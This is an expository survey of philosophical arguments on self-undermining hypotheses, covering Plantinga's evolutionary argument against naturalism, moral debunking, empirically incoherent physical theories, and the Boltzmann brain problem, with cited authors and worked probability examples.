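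When James Van Cleve asked for the principle behind this step, Plantinga suggested that an undefeated defeater for the reliability of a source is also a defeater for any belief that you think comes only from that source. This is plausible for a single source, such as a broken thermometer, but applying it to all our faculties together means treating sight, memory and arithmetic as one instrument. Separate faculties can sometimes check one another, as when someone feels a stick that looks bent in water and finds that it is straight. Paul Churchland has argued that scientific theories do not depend on our native faculties alone, because scientists also use instruments and better methods of testing. In *Plantinga's Innocent Assumption*, DeStefano (2023) thinks this reply succeeds for the theory of evolution, but treats whether it succeeds for naturalism as a separate question. Plantinga could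 answer that scientists still need their native faculties to read their instruments.

A narrower version of the argument avoids much of this dispute. *Plantinga's EAAN revisited* discusses a version in which R covers only metaphysical beliefs, so a defeater for R affects only those beliefs. The first step is then easier to accept, because mistakes about the ultimate nature of reality rarely threaten survival. The defeater would still apply to naturalism, which is itself a metaphysical belief. But naturalists who accept this version can keep trusting their senses, their memories and the fossil record. They can then say that naturalism is a modest conclusion from scientific findings, although they still have to show that the reasoning they use to reach it is sound.

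Theists may have a similar problem. According to Fitelson and Sober, neither a naturalist nor a theist who trusts her reasoning because God designed it can answer someone who doubts everything without begging the question. Mirza (2008), in *A user's guide to the evolutionary argument against naturalism*, considers this kind of reply and two other standard objections. These objections assume that Plantinga infers unreliability from a low probability, and Mirza argues that most of them fail if Plantinga's point is instead about the kind of process that produced our beliefs.

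Tyler Wunder found a technical problem for theists who use the argument. Plantinga holds that God exists necessarily if at all, so if God exists, the objective probability of naturalism is zero and objective probabilities conditional on naturalism are undefined. Plantinga accepted the point and suggested using epistemic probability, which concerns how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Perry Hendricks suggested replacing naturalism with the weaker claim that God did not act to make his creatures' faculties reliable. Hendricks and Anderson notice that this repair could prove too much. Presumably nobody acted to make God's faculties reliable either, so by the same reasoning God would have a defeater for all his beliefs. Hendricks and Anderson disagree about whether any of the possible answers works.

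Plantinga once also argued that N and E are probably false. He assumed that R is almost certainly true and is much more likely if God exists, so this was an ordinary rebuttal. Fitelson and Sober show that the argument's assumptions conflict. If naturalism with evolution and traditional theism are the only serious options and start out about equally probable, R cannot be nearly certain when one of them makes it unlikely. If the probability of R is 0.41 given naturalism with evolution, as Plantinga estimates, and 1 given theism, its overall probability is only about 0.7. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admits that this argument contained an error but says that the main one is unaffected.

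The main argument may also undermine itself. If naturalists have to doubt all their beliefs, they have to doubt the estimate that R is improbable, and they then lose their reason to doubt R. The geologist was in a similar loop, but she got out of it by a calculation, and here the doubt covers that calculation too. Moon reports that Plantinga has two replies. The first is that naturalists will go round the loop without ever reaching a stable belief, and the second is that the defeater remains in any case. Going round the loop would be bad enough for naturalists, but they can refuse to enter it if they have better reason to trust their faculties than to accept the estimate.

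### Evolutionary debunking of morality

Other philosophers have used evolution to cast doubt on moral beliefs alone. Their usual target is moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. In 2006 Sharon Street, Richard Joyce and Philip Kitcher published arguments of this type. Most people find it obvious, for instance, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Ancestors who felt this way probably left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. In Moon's version, which follows Plantinga's form, reliable moral faculties are improbable given moral realism and evolution, so a realist who accepts evolution has a defeater for her moral beliefs.

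This is mostly a case of undercutting. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo describes someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 in a moral claim and then finds it intuitively right. If she thinks she would have this intuition with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, her credence rises to 0.9. If she then learns that evolution would have given her the intuition with the same probability either way, her credence should go back to 0.5. Someone who had other reasons for the claim, and started at 0.8, should go back to 0.8. Yeo therefore thinks debunkers can only tell people to reduce their confidence by some amount, and can only say this to people who relied on their intuitions.

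Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would not refute moral realism, because someone could believe that there are moral truths without having any idea what they are. Plantinga's argument, by contrast, is supposed to remove the justification for naturalism itself. Stacey and McNabb (2025), in *Sola Scriptura and the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, make an argument about religion that resembles Plantinga's more closely. It concerns Protestants who hold that scripture is the highest authority and that the Catholic and Eastern churches have fallen into error. Stacey and McNabb argue that if so many Christians went wrong, it is improbable that any Protestant can reliably form true beliefs about disputed doctrines, including the doctrine about scripture.

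Many realists answer the moral argument by appealing to a moral claim. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, he argues, so it pushed them roughly towards the moral truth. Katia Vavova and others reply that this begs the question, since the belief that survival is good is one of the beliefs in question.

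Moon thinks that the charge is correct if realists already have a defeater, but that they may instead be trying to deflect one. Critics would then need the principle that nobody can protect a faculty from doubt by using beliefs that depend on it. Moon argues that this principle is false, because a person who knows beforehand that she is immune to XX can use that knowledge, even though it depends on the faculties that XX attacks. But the realist's situation seems closer to another of Moon's cases, in which someone learns that her dinner contained a drug that ruins most people's colour vision and cannot dismiss the worry by pointing out that the wall is red. Moon suspects that the realist is in this position, but cannot prove it. Enoch's claim does seem similar to the belief that the wall is red, since his only reasons to trust it depend on our moral sense.

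Debunkers also have to explain why their doubts about morality don't extend to their own premises. They rely on biology, which depends on perception and inference, and evolution shaped those too. They can reply that truth helps to explain why perception was useful. We can't explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a tiger was near without mentioning the tiger, but we can explain why it helped them to believe in duties to their children by mentioning only the children and their chances of survival. This reply assumes that Plantinga is wrong about perception. If false beliefs about tigers would have served Paul just as well, the debunker's argument undermines the biology it relies on as well as morality.

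The doubt can also come back through the claim that reliable moral faculties are improbable. Moon reports Vavova's view that if the probability were merely unknown, the argument would be too much like ordinary scepticism, which realists can answer in the usual ways. But a debunker who says the probability is low needs some idea of what is morally true. Evolution pushed us towards cooperation and care for children, which was the right direction only if these are good, and a debunker who has set aside all moral beliefs cannot say whether they are. The best reply is probably that there are countless possible moral codes and evolution would have hit on the true one only by luck. But this treats the codes as about equally likely to be true, much as Plantinga did when he gave each belief a 0.5 chance.

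Finally, debunkers say that people ought to give up beliefs that come from an unreliable source. This is a claim about what people have reason to believe, and evolution presumably shaped our sense of good reasons too. Debunkers who doubt every belief about what we have reason to do or think therefore can't keep the claim, at least if those reasons are also independent of what anyone thinks, though debunkers who doubt only moral beliefs can. Street can avoid this difficulty because she thinks the argument threatens our beliefs only if realism is true. She can give up realism and still say that people have reasons, as long as she takes those reasons to depend on our attitudes.

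## Physical theories that cast doubt on the records used to test them

A few theories in physics seem to imply that the readings that support them never happened, so even people who trust their senses and reasoning can have reason to doubt their records. Philosophers, following Jeffrey Barrett, call such a theory empirically incoherent because its truth would undermine the empirical justification for believing it.

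Barrett (1996), in *Empirical Adequacy and the Availability of Reliable Records in Quantum Mechanics*, starts from the premise that people need reliable records of past measurements to judge whether a theory's predictions fit the evidence. If an empirically incoherent theory is true, there are no such records. Like other self-undermining hypotheses, it may still be true, since nothing guarantees that science can succeed in investigating nature, as Wüthrich (2020) points out in *One time, two times, or no time?*, but nobody could find out by experiment that it was.

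### Measurements without results

Barrett's main examples come from quantum mechanics. When physicists measure an electron's spin along some direction, they always find either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of the up and down states in which, on the standard interpretation, it has neither spin. In the textbook theory, such states change smoothly and predictably between measurements, but during a measurement they collapse at random into either up or down. Observers and their instruments are physical systems too, so it is hard to see why measurements should follow a different rule. This is the measurement problem, and in the 1950s Hugh Everett proposed to solve it by dropping the collapse.

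The simplest version of this proposal, the bare theory, drops the collapse and leaves the standard interpretation of superpositions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* explains what would then happen to an observer who measures an electron's spin:

1. If the electron is up, she records "up". If anyone asks, she says that she got a definite result.
2. If the electron is down, she records "down", and again says that she got a definite result.
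3. The smooth rule is linear, which means that a superposition of two starting states turns into the matching superposition of their outcomes. So if the electron is in a superposition, she ends up in a superposition of recording "up" and recording "down".
4. In both parts of this superposition she says that she got a definite result. She is therefore certain to say so, although she has recorded neither "up" nor "down".

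If she measured the electron again, she would report the same result as before, and a colleague who checked her work would agree with her. After a long series of measurements, she would believe that her results were random and had the frequencies that textbooks predict, even though there had been no results. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics because particular readings matched its predictions, and if the bare theory is true, those readings do not exist.

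The bare theory predicts that the observer will believe she got some definite result or other, so that belief is no evidence against the theory. A more specific belief, such as that she got "up", would refute the theory if she could be sure she had it, but the theory also implies that she could not tell whether she had a specific belief or only the general one.

The encyclopedia also mentions a problem that seems more damaging. If the bare theory were true, it would almost never be a definite fact that a particular observer believed anything or even existed. So the theory makes it very unlikely that anyone would even seem to get results, and any rival theory in which observers definitely exist better explains why people seem to get them.

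Some other theories without collapse avoid undermining their own evidence by allowing definite records. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement leaves one observer with a definite record of "up" and another with a definite record of "down", though its supporters still have to explain why the probabilities come out right. Barrett finds that John Bell's reading of Everett fails. On that reading, the arrangement of particles at one moment has no connection with their arrangement a moment earlier, so the ink in a notebook is no evidence about yesterday's experiment. Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions, avoids the problem only for observers who record their results in a special way.

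### Theories without space and time

General relativity, the current theory of gravity, treats matter as if it were not quantum mechanical, so physicists expect to replace it with a quantum theory of gravity. In many of the candidate theories, space and time are not part of the world at the most basic level. *Spacetime is as spacetime does* (Lam and Wüthrich 2018) says that experimental data always seem to consist of some object, such as the pointer on a dial, having a certain position at a certain time. Bell called things of this kind local beables. These theories therefore look like another case of empirical incoherence, because if there are no places or times, there are no pointer positions, and so apparently no data.

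Huggett and Wüthrich (2012), in *Emergent Spacetime and Empirical (In)coherence*, reply that spacetime can be real without being fundamental. Water is liquid although no single molecule of it is, and molecular theory does not make liquids unreal. Similarly, the pointers on instruments can have positions if space arises from the collective behaviour of things that are not in space. The charge of empirical incoherence then holds only against a theory from which physicists cannot recover anything like spacetime.

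Spacetime is much harder to recover from some theories than from others. Some theories replace continuous spacetime with a lattice of points, which Huggett and Wüthrich compare to the discovery that apparently continuous matter consists of atoms. Causal set theory keeps only a relation of cause and effect between basic events, without lengths or durations. Almost all the structures its basic axioms allow look nothing like a spacetime, so its supporters need further laws to exclude them. In loop quantum gravity, neighbouring parts of the fundamental network can be far apart in the space that emerges from it.

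Non-commutative geometry departs furthest from the ordinary idea of space. It contains no points, and its coordinates can't be multiplied in either order with the same result, so x times y does not equal y times x. Yet physicists can translate it into a theory of fields in ordinary space, with an altered rule for multiplying the fields, and use the translation to predict how particles scatter. Huggett and Wüthrich conclude that leaving spacetime out of a theory's foundations need not make it hard to derive predictions about things in spacetime.

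Tim Maudlin objects that a derivation of this kind may be only a mathematical trick. An ingenious enough person could devise a code in which the cracks in a ceiling spell out last night's football scores, but the scores would not really be in the ceiling. Maudlin therefore requires the derived structure to be "physically salient", and *When the actual world is not even possible* (2018) accepts this as a necessary condition for escaping the charge.

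Huggett and Wüthrich answer that our sense of what is physically salient comes from theories that assume space and describe larger things as made up of smaller things within it. Followers of Descartes similarly insisted that matter could act only by contact, but Newton's theory of gravity succeeded even though it broke that rule. Huggett and Wüthrich argue that when a derivation agrees in quantitative detail with what we observe, the agreement is evidence both for the theory and for the salience of the derivation. This is a good answer as long as physicists do not tailor the derivation to the data. A code that turns the ceiling into last night's scores also agrees with the data, but it would be impressive only if it predicted next week's scores too.

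Later work is about how much of spacetime a theory has to recover. Lam and Wüthrich argue that it is enough to recover the features that play a part in producing evidence. *Beyond the Metric* (2026) similarly proposes that a theory is coherent if it recovers the conditions that let observers, detectors and records stand in stable spatial and temporal relations. A finished theory could meet these requirements, but in 2020 Wüthrich still described loop quantum gravity as under construction.

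In *The (A)temporal Emergence of Spacetime* (2017), Huggett and Wüthrich admit a gap in their original answer. Some theories allow a universe with spacetime in one region and none in another, perhaps near the Big Bang. People in the region with spacetime can gather evidence for such a theory, although their inferences about the other region will be unusually weak. The same theory may also allow a universe in which spacetime never emerges, where nobody could gather evidence. Huggett and Wüthrich conclude that a theory is empirically incoherent only relative to a particular universe it allows. Our universe contains instruments, so the possibility of a universe without spacetime gives us no reason to distrust them.

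### The direction of time

Statistical mechanics raises a different doubt, since it allows records to exist but seems to make it improbable that they are accurate. It explains heat and the behaviour of gases and other large systems by the motions of their particles. A macrostate describes a system by properties such as temperature and pressure, while a microstate gives the exact position and velocity of every particle. Entropy measures how many microstates fit a macrostate. Far more of them fit a gas that fills a box than a gas that sits in one corner, so the spread-out gas has higher entropy. If all the microstates that fit the present macrostate are equally probable, a gas in a corner will almost certainly spread out. This is the usual explanation of the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system typically does not fall.

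The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. Suppose a half-melted ice cube is floating in a cup of coffee at noon. Nearly all the microstates that fit this scene lead to a more melted cube at five past twelve. But by the same reasoning, nearly all of them came from a more melted cube at five to twelve, so the ice probably formed by itself in warm coffee.

This reasoning also applies to records. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (Chen 2020) uses the example of a photograph of Chen at age five. Most of the microstates that fit the present world, including the photograph, came from a past with higher entropy, in which no such child existed and the image formed by chance. The notebooks that record the experiments behind statistical mechanics would be just as unreliable.

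The philosopher David Albert blocks this inference with an assumption he calls the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. We start with the microstates that fit this beginning and work forward, instead of treating all the microstates that fit the present as equally probable. A half-melted ice cube in coffee is then much more likely to have come from a freezer than to have formed there, and a photograph of a child is much more likely to have come from a camera pointed at a child than to have formed by chance. Albert and Barry Loewer suggest that the Past Hypothesis could be a fundamental law of nature.

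The Past Hypothesis is a very strong assumption. Chen cites Roger Penrose's estimate that the initial macrostate takes up only one part in 10 to the power 10<sup>123</sup> of the space of possible microstates. Traces of the early universe can't support the hypothesis on their own, because they are trustworthy only if something like it is true. Its defenders accept it as the best explanation of what we see now.

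### Chen's rival hypothesis

Chen favours the Past Hypothesis but argues that it is not enough. If the universe lasts long enough, it will reach equilibrium, the state of highest entropy, and chance fluctuations will then occasionally produce exact duplicates of us. Defenders of the Past Hypothesis must therefore add the self-locating belief that we live in the first epoch, before equilibrium.

But a rival theory can include a similar addition. Suppose the universe had no special beginning, and we live in what Chen calls a Boltzmann bubble, a random fluctuation that produced the present world, complete with planets, people and photographs. So that its contents fit together, Chen specifies that the bubble must be in a state that a low-entropy beginning could also have produced. The two theories then give our present evidence the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Chen also thinks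 they are about equally simple and should have about the same prior. If they are the only options, each gets a credence of about 0.5, and so does the claim that most of our beliefs about the past are false.

An obvious reply is that the rival is empirically incoherent. We take it seriously only because of experiments in physics, and if it is true, those experiments probably never took place. Chen accepts that this should remove much of our credence in the rival as it stands, but then modifies it so that the fluctuation reached its lowest entropy 500 years ago and everything since has happened normally. On this version, all the great experiments since the scientific revolution took place and their records are sound, but the Middle Ages did not happen as we think they did.

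Chen argues that we should not think the bubble more likely to go back 14 billion years than 500, because larger fluctuations are much rarer than smaller ones. The charge of incoherence counts against the shortest histories, but it does not remove the doubt about everything before those 500 years.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the two theories deserve equal priors. Chen defines the rival partly by what the standard theory predicts, and anyone could copy a successful theory in this way and then deny its account of the past. Chen replies that the assumption that we live in the first epoch is just as artificial, and that the rival, unlike a story about an evil demon, needs no complicated additions. In practice Chen would like to give the rival a very low prior, but wants a general principle that would justify doing so.

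Physicists have not settled whether fluctuations of this kind can happen, and Chen also considers the possibility that they cannot. Someone who gave that possibility a credence of 0.6 would have 0.4 left for a universe with fluctuations. They could then give the rival hypothesis at most about 0.2, which is still high for the view that the Norman Conquest never happened.

### Using the laws against the records

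In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, Rovelli and Wolpert (2024) question the evidence behind the argument that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, a brain that formed by chance with false memories. The sceptic argues that our present data and the laws of physics together make it probable that the data arose by chance. Rovelli and Wolpert accept this step, but ask how the sceptic knows the laws. The same question applies to any argument that uses physical laws to discredit all our records.

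Laws relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another, so nobody can infer them from data about a single moment. Physicists also need to know how past experiments began, and they learn this from records. That leaves two possibilities:

- If we assume R, we can infer L from D. But R also implies that the records did not arise by chance.
- If we do not assume R, we have no reason to believe L, and the sceptic's argument cannot start.

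The sceptic therefore uses the records to establish the laws, then leaves them out when drawing the conclusion. Rovelli and Wolpert compare this to a murder trial. One video shows that Bob was angry with John and was in the house when John died, and Bob's fingerprints are on the gun. A second video shows a burglar taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. The first video makes Bob's guilt probable only to a jury that has not seen the second.

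Rovelli and Wolpert argue that how probable we should think it is that our records are false depends on what we have reason to believe. How we found out about the laws therefore matters, even if, as a sceptic might object, the laws hold whether or not anyone knows them. The geologist in the earlier example could calculate what strongly magnetic ore would do to her tape because her physics did not come from that tape. The sceptic about records has no source for the laws that is independent of the records in doubt.

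Ordinary science also involves circular reasoning. We believe the second law of thermodynamics because of records, and records seem to be reliable only because of the second law. Footprints on a beach, for instance, are evidence of a walker only if the sand was smooth beforehand. Rovelli and Wolpert think this circularity is harmless because the resulting picture is coherent and makes successful predictions. Coherence doesn't prove that the picture is true, but it is an advantage over the sceptic's picture, which is incoherent.

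Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process whose rules are the same in both directions of time. The mathematics does not determine which known values of entropy to use. Using only today's value implies that our records arose by chance, while using only a low value at the Big Bang gives the Past Hypothesis. They object to both choices because good Bayesian reasoning uses all the data that we consider reliable. Using both values can rule out the conclusion that our records arose by chance, although in some versions of the calculation entropy would still have been slightly higher in the very recent past than it is now.

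Suppose someone is 95% sure that the records are reliable, and 95% sure that, if they are, we are in a chance fluctuation. She must then be about 90% sure that the records are reliable and that we are in a fluctuation, so she cannot also think that a fluctuation would almost certainly make the records unreliable. Wolpert and colleagues explain that the charge of circularity shows only that she must give up at least one of these opinions, not which one. They conclude that the standard argument does not establish the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and that the standard criticisms do not refute it.

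More questionably, they suggest that before astronomers had evidence of the Big Bang, scientists should arguably have concluded that they were Boltzmann brains, unless they had other arguments. But those scientists had diaries, old thermometer readings and memories of whole ice cubes, many of which they considered reliable. By the rule that people should use all their reliable data, they should have included those in the calculation. They could then have ruled out a fluctuation that began that morning, though perhaps not one that began long before their oldest records.

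Wolpert and colleagues describe such a case, in which entropy was at its lowest in the year 1000. Like Chen's 500-year bubble, this hypothesis leaves the records of modern physics intact, so its supporters can appeal to the laws without contradicting themselves. But they cannot easily justify using the laws to reject older records, such as a charter from the year 900. They reject these records because most of the microstates that fit the world in 1000 came from a past with higher entropy. The same reasoning about the world in 1500 or 1900, however, gives the wrong account of the years before, as the records they accept show. They can reply that their hypothesis predicts these failures, since all of them come after 1000. Even so, their way of inferring the past has failed at every date where they can check it.

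## Boltzmann brains

Chen's bubble contains a whole planet and its people, but chance fluctuations that produce only a single brain would be far more common. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious observer that forms when scattered particles happen to come together as a working brain. It may have the same experiences as you for a moment before it falls apart. It may seem to remember a childhood, but nothing it remembers took place.

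The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and that we live in a rare region that has fluctuated away from it. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* recounts that Arthur Eddington found a flaw in this idea in 1931. Small fluctuations are much more common than large ones, so if Boltzmann was right, our surroundings should be as disordered as they can be while still containing an observer. Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo later considered the extreme case, in which the typical observer is a bare brain with nothing around it.

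### Models that predict them

A universe produces vast numbers of Boltzmann brains if it lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating. For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to expect this, because they thought the universe would either collapse or expand until there was no matter left to form a brain. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, explains this by a constant energy of empty space. If that energy never changes, the universe will approach a state in which every region has a horizon that no signal from outside can cross. This horizon gives off a faint heat, which Maggiani puts at about 2 × 10<sup>-30</sup> degrees above absolute zero. Because this heat would keep the universe slightly warm forever, the fluctuations may also continue forever.

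Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each about as large as the part of ours that we can observe. One lasts about as long as ours has so far, and the other lasts long enough for its contents to return to nearly any earlier arrangement. Each contains between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>124</sup> ordinary observers, who evolved after a Big Bang. Boltzmann brains form at a rate of roughly 1 divided by a number with 10<sup>66</sup> digits, so the short-lived universe almost certainly has none. The long-lived one lasts for a number of seconds with about 10<sup>122</sup> digits. Dividing this by a number with 10<sup>66</sup> digits still leaves a number with about 10<sup>122</sup> digits, so Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers there. Changing the estimate of a brain's minimum size makes no practical difference.

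Our universe may not behave like this. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that the empty space of the far future would settle into a quantum state that never changes, so no brains would form. Their argument depends on disputed questions about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Another possibility is that a small region of space could drop to a lower energy, and the change could spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. To prevent the brains from forming, this would have to happen often enough to outpace the expansion of space. Don Page has estimated that, at that rate, our universe would decay within about 20 billion years.

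Multiverse theories have the same problem. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes a universe with a few normal observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, so an observer picked at random would be a Boltzmann brain. Physicists have not agreed on how to compare numbers of observers across a multiverse.

### The argument that you are one of them

Sceptics can use these models in an argument with two steps:

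1. Scientific evidence supports a model in which Boltzmann brains make up nearly all the observers who ever have your present experiences, so you should be confident that the model is true.
2. If the model is true, nothing in your experience tells you which of these observers you are, so you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

Pittard illustrates the second step with a world that contains 1,000 exact duplicates of you, 999 of which are Boltzmann brains. If you suppose that you live in this world, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be 999/1,000. If you are 80% sure that you live in such a world, you should therefore be about 80% sure that you are a Boltzmann brain.

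This step relies on a principle called Center Indifference. A centred world is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it. Under this principle, you should give equal credence to any two centred worlds that belong to the same possible world and fit your evidence. David Builes, who defends this version, argues that there is nothing to favour one over the other. Simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit the data, can't decide between them because both involve exactly the same world and differ only on who you are in it. Avni (2022), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, compares the situation to being dealt a face-down card from a deck made up almost entirely of queens, where you should be confident that you have a queen.

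Some philosophers would block the argument at an earlier step by denying that Boltzmann brains are conscious, or by counting facts about your surroundings as part of your evidence. If your evidence includes the fact that you are sitting in a chair, you cannot be a brain in empty space. Maggiani replies that chance would also produce people, solar systems and even galaxies. Inhabitants of such systems could sit in real chairs but would still be wrong about the distant past.

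### Carroll's near-zero prior

Many cosmologists reject these models because, if one were true, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains, and we are not. Carroll thinks this argument is too quick to assume that we are not. Seeing that we have arms and legs doesn't settle the question, because chance also produces whole people. We could use a telescope to detect radiation left over from the Big Bang, then check a few seconds later that it is still there. But if such a model were true, nearly all observers who seem to remember doing this would be chance fluctuations with a false memory of the first look.

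The simple argument also assumes that you are equally likely to be any intelligent observer, an assumption James Hartle and Mark Srednicki have criticised. Suppose biochemists calculate a 50% chance of life in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if there is life, a trillion intelligent beings live there. If we were equally likely to be any intelligent being in the Solar System, the fact that we are human would lower this probability to less than 1%, even though nobody had looked at Jupiter. Carroll avoids this result by comparing you only with observers who have exactly your evidence. You know that you don't live on Jupiter, so this comparison excludes its inhabitants but still includes your Boltzmann duplicates.

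Carroll therefore gives up the claim that we have evidence against being chance fluctuations, and relies on cognitive instability instead. Anyone who concludes from physics that they live in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains should also conclude that their knowledge of physics probably arose by chance. Since nobody could justifiably believe such a theory, Carroll recommends giving it a prior of zero or nearly zero. Cosmologists whose model predicts such a universe should modify it or look for a better one.

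Matthew Kotzen objects that a theory can be cognitively unstable without being improbable, such as the theory that conspirators control all of a person's evidence. Maggiani also reports an objection from Elga. Suppose people build a machine that will create a huge number of deceived observers if it detects a nuclear war. If there is no war, nobody will ever create any. Carroll's rule seems to give a world dominated by deceived observers a probability of almost zero. So either building the machine would make nuclear war almost impossible, or something would always stop people from building it, and neither is believable.

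Avni objects that Carroll's rule would radically revise scientific method. Suppose you are in fact an ordinary observer, and physicists really have given you strong evidence that there will be many Boltzmann brains. Believing them would not be unstable, but a prior of zero would still rule it out. The rule also fits badly with evidence for related claims. For example, the claim that the universe will expand forever does not undermine itself, and physicists could confirm it in the usual way. Claims of this kind together imply that there will be many Boltzmann brains, and it is hard to see how physicists could keep confirming them while the probability of that conclusion stayed near zero.

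Avni's own solution is surprising. Suppose you seem to remember strong evidence that there are many Boltzmann brains. Avni holds that if you are an ordinary observer, you should believe this evidence. He also holds that you should think you are a Boltzmann brain if there are many of them, and an ordinary observer if there are few. To see what follows, suppose each of these judgements has odds of 100 to 1:

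| | You are an ordinary observer | You are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| There are many Boltzmann brains | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| There are few Boltzmann brains | 100 | 1 |

The numbers are relative weights. If you are a Boltzmann brain, the odds are a million to one that there are many, even though your memories of the evidence are then worthless. Avni accepts this and concludes that, with strong enough evidence, you should believe you are a Boltzmann brain. The reasoning is valid, but the top left figure is doubtful. An ordinary observer who seems to remember strong evidence may have been misled about what physicists found, in which case there may be few Boltzmann brains.

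### Orderly experiences and random brains

In a 2020 paper, Sinan Dogramaci argued that our evidence supports many conclusions besides how many Boltzmann brains there will be. It also supports the conclusion that we have bodies and live on Earth, so we should believe this too. Every Boltzmann brain with the same experiences should also believe it, and would be wrong. Avni replies with a series of cases. Suppose scientists are going to put 90% of people your age into vats, where a computer will give them the experiences they would have had anyway. You should be 90% sure that you will end up in a vat. It seems to make no difference if the scientists have already done this, if they did it at birth, or if the brains formed by chance instead.

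Replacing the scientists with chance may matter, though, because scientists could give every brain orderly experiences, while chance hardly ever would. Dogramaci and Schoenfield use this difference in a Bayesian argument. Suppose that before you learned any cosmology, the odds that you were a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100. Your evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, so the ratio would have to be 100 to 1 to make them even. Dogramaci and Schoenfield think the real prior odds are much lower, which would make the required ratio even higher.

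They argue that the actual ratio is less than 1. An ordinary observer's experiences have to fit a stable environment most of the time, but a random brain could have any experience at all, including an incoherent jumble of sensations. Because a random brain has more possible experiences, each one is less probable. If an ordinary observer could have a million equally likely experiences and a Boltzmann brain a billion, yours would be 1,000 times less probable if you were a Boltzmann brain. The odds that you are one would then fall from 1:100 to 1:100,000.

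One might object that in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, even the brains with orderly experiences outnumber ordinary observers. Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept that your evidence may support the specific hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain with exactly these experiences. Similarly, seeming to see a cup of coffee supports the hypothesis that you are hallucinating a cup of coffee, but it need not support the general hypothesis that you are hallucinating.

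Their calculation alone is consistent with Center Indifference, but they would also accept a well-supported model full of Boltzmann brains, and this conflicts with the principle. In the world with 1,000 duplicates, they would be confident of being the one ordinary observer, whereas under Center Indifference their credence in this should be 1 in 1,000. They therefore need to reject the principle, which they argue has an absurd consequence.

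Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of the brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Their argument runs as follows:

1. By Center Indifference, you are more likely to be a Boltzmann brain if H is true than if it is false.
2. It follows that H is more probable if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary observer.
3. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is random, so it cannot make H likely. The probability of H is then less than a half.
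4. So the probability of H is also less than a half if you are an ordinary observer, whatever your evidence is.

This would apply even to a reliable scientist who had examined a huge sample of the brains that shared her evidence and found that they were all Boltzmann brains. It seems absurd that she could not conclude that most brains with her evidence were Boltzmann brains.

Pittard defends Center Indifference by rejecting step 3. H is a claim about brains with your evidence, and Boltzmann brains could be rare in general but still make up nearly all the brains with that evidence. Suppose that, among brains with orderly experiences, there is one Boltzmann brain for every 1,000 ordinary observers. A machine picks 1,000 of these brains at random and displays how many are Boltzmann brains, and you seem to see the number 1,000. The chance that an ordinary observer would see this result is less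 than 1 in 10<sup>3,000</sup>. A Boltzmann brain that seemed to see such a display would be equally likely to seem to see any number from 0 to 1,000, so its chance is 1 in 1,001. Almost anyone who seems to see this result is therefore a Boltzmann brain. If you are a Boltzmann brain with this evidence, H is very probable.

Pittard's defence needs a further assumption in some cases. If there are 999 Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer with orderly experiences, Boltzmann brains make up only about 73% of the brains expected to see the number 1,000, well short of 99%. Pittard answers that brains may be so scarce, compared with the number of possible experiences, that at most one ever sees this result. If that one is a Boltzmann brain, then 100% of the brains with this evidence are Boltzmann brains and H is true. This shows that supporters of Center Indifference can reasonably reject step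 3, but not that the principle is true. Pittard accepts that other concerns about it remain.

### Elga's small and large universes

Elga holds that theories with many Boltzmann brains do not cause instability, whether or not Center Indifference is true. If it is false, you can be confident that you are an ordinary human in a large universe full of Boltzmann brains. You can then trust your evidence about the universe, so accepting such a theory does not undermine the evidence for it.

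If the principle is true, you should doubt that you are an ordinary human in a large universe. Elga then compares two of the remaining hypotheses:

- SmallHuman: the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains, and you are an ordinary human.
- LargeBB: the universe is large, it contains many Boltzmann brains, and you are one of them.

Your evidence is unlikely if SmallHuman is true, because people in a small universe would not normally find signs that it was large. But it may be far less likely if LargeBB is true, because random brains have a wide range of experiences. Suppose that one human in a billion would get such misleading evidence in a small universe, and that only one Boltzmann brain in 10<sup>30</sup> has orderly experiences. Even if all the orderly ones seemed to have this evidence, it would favour SmallHuman by about 10<sup>21</sup> to 1. Unless LargeBB had an enormously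 higher prior probability, you should conclude that the universe is small. *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* reaches a similar conclusion against theories dominated by Boltzmann brains.

Someone who believes that they are human has already taken the evidence for a large universe into account, so their belief gives them no new reason to trust that evidence and restart the loop. The evidence supports a large universe by the usual standards of cosmology, but those standards ignore the chance that the person seeing it is a Boltzmann brain.

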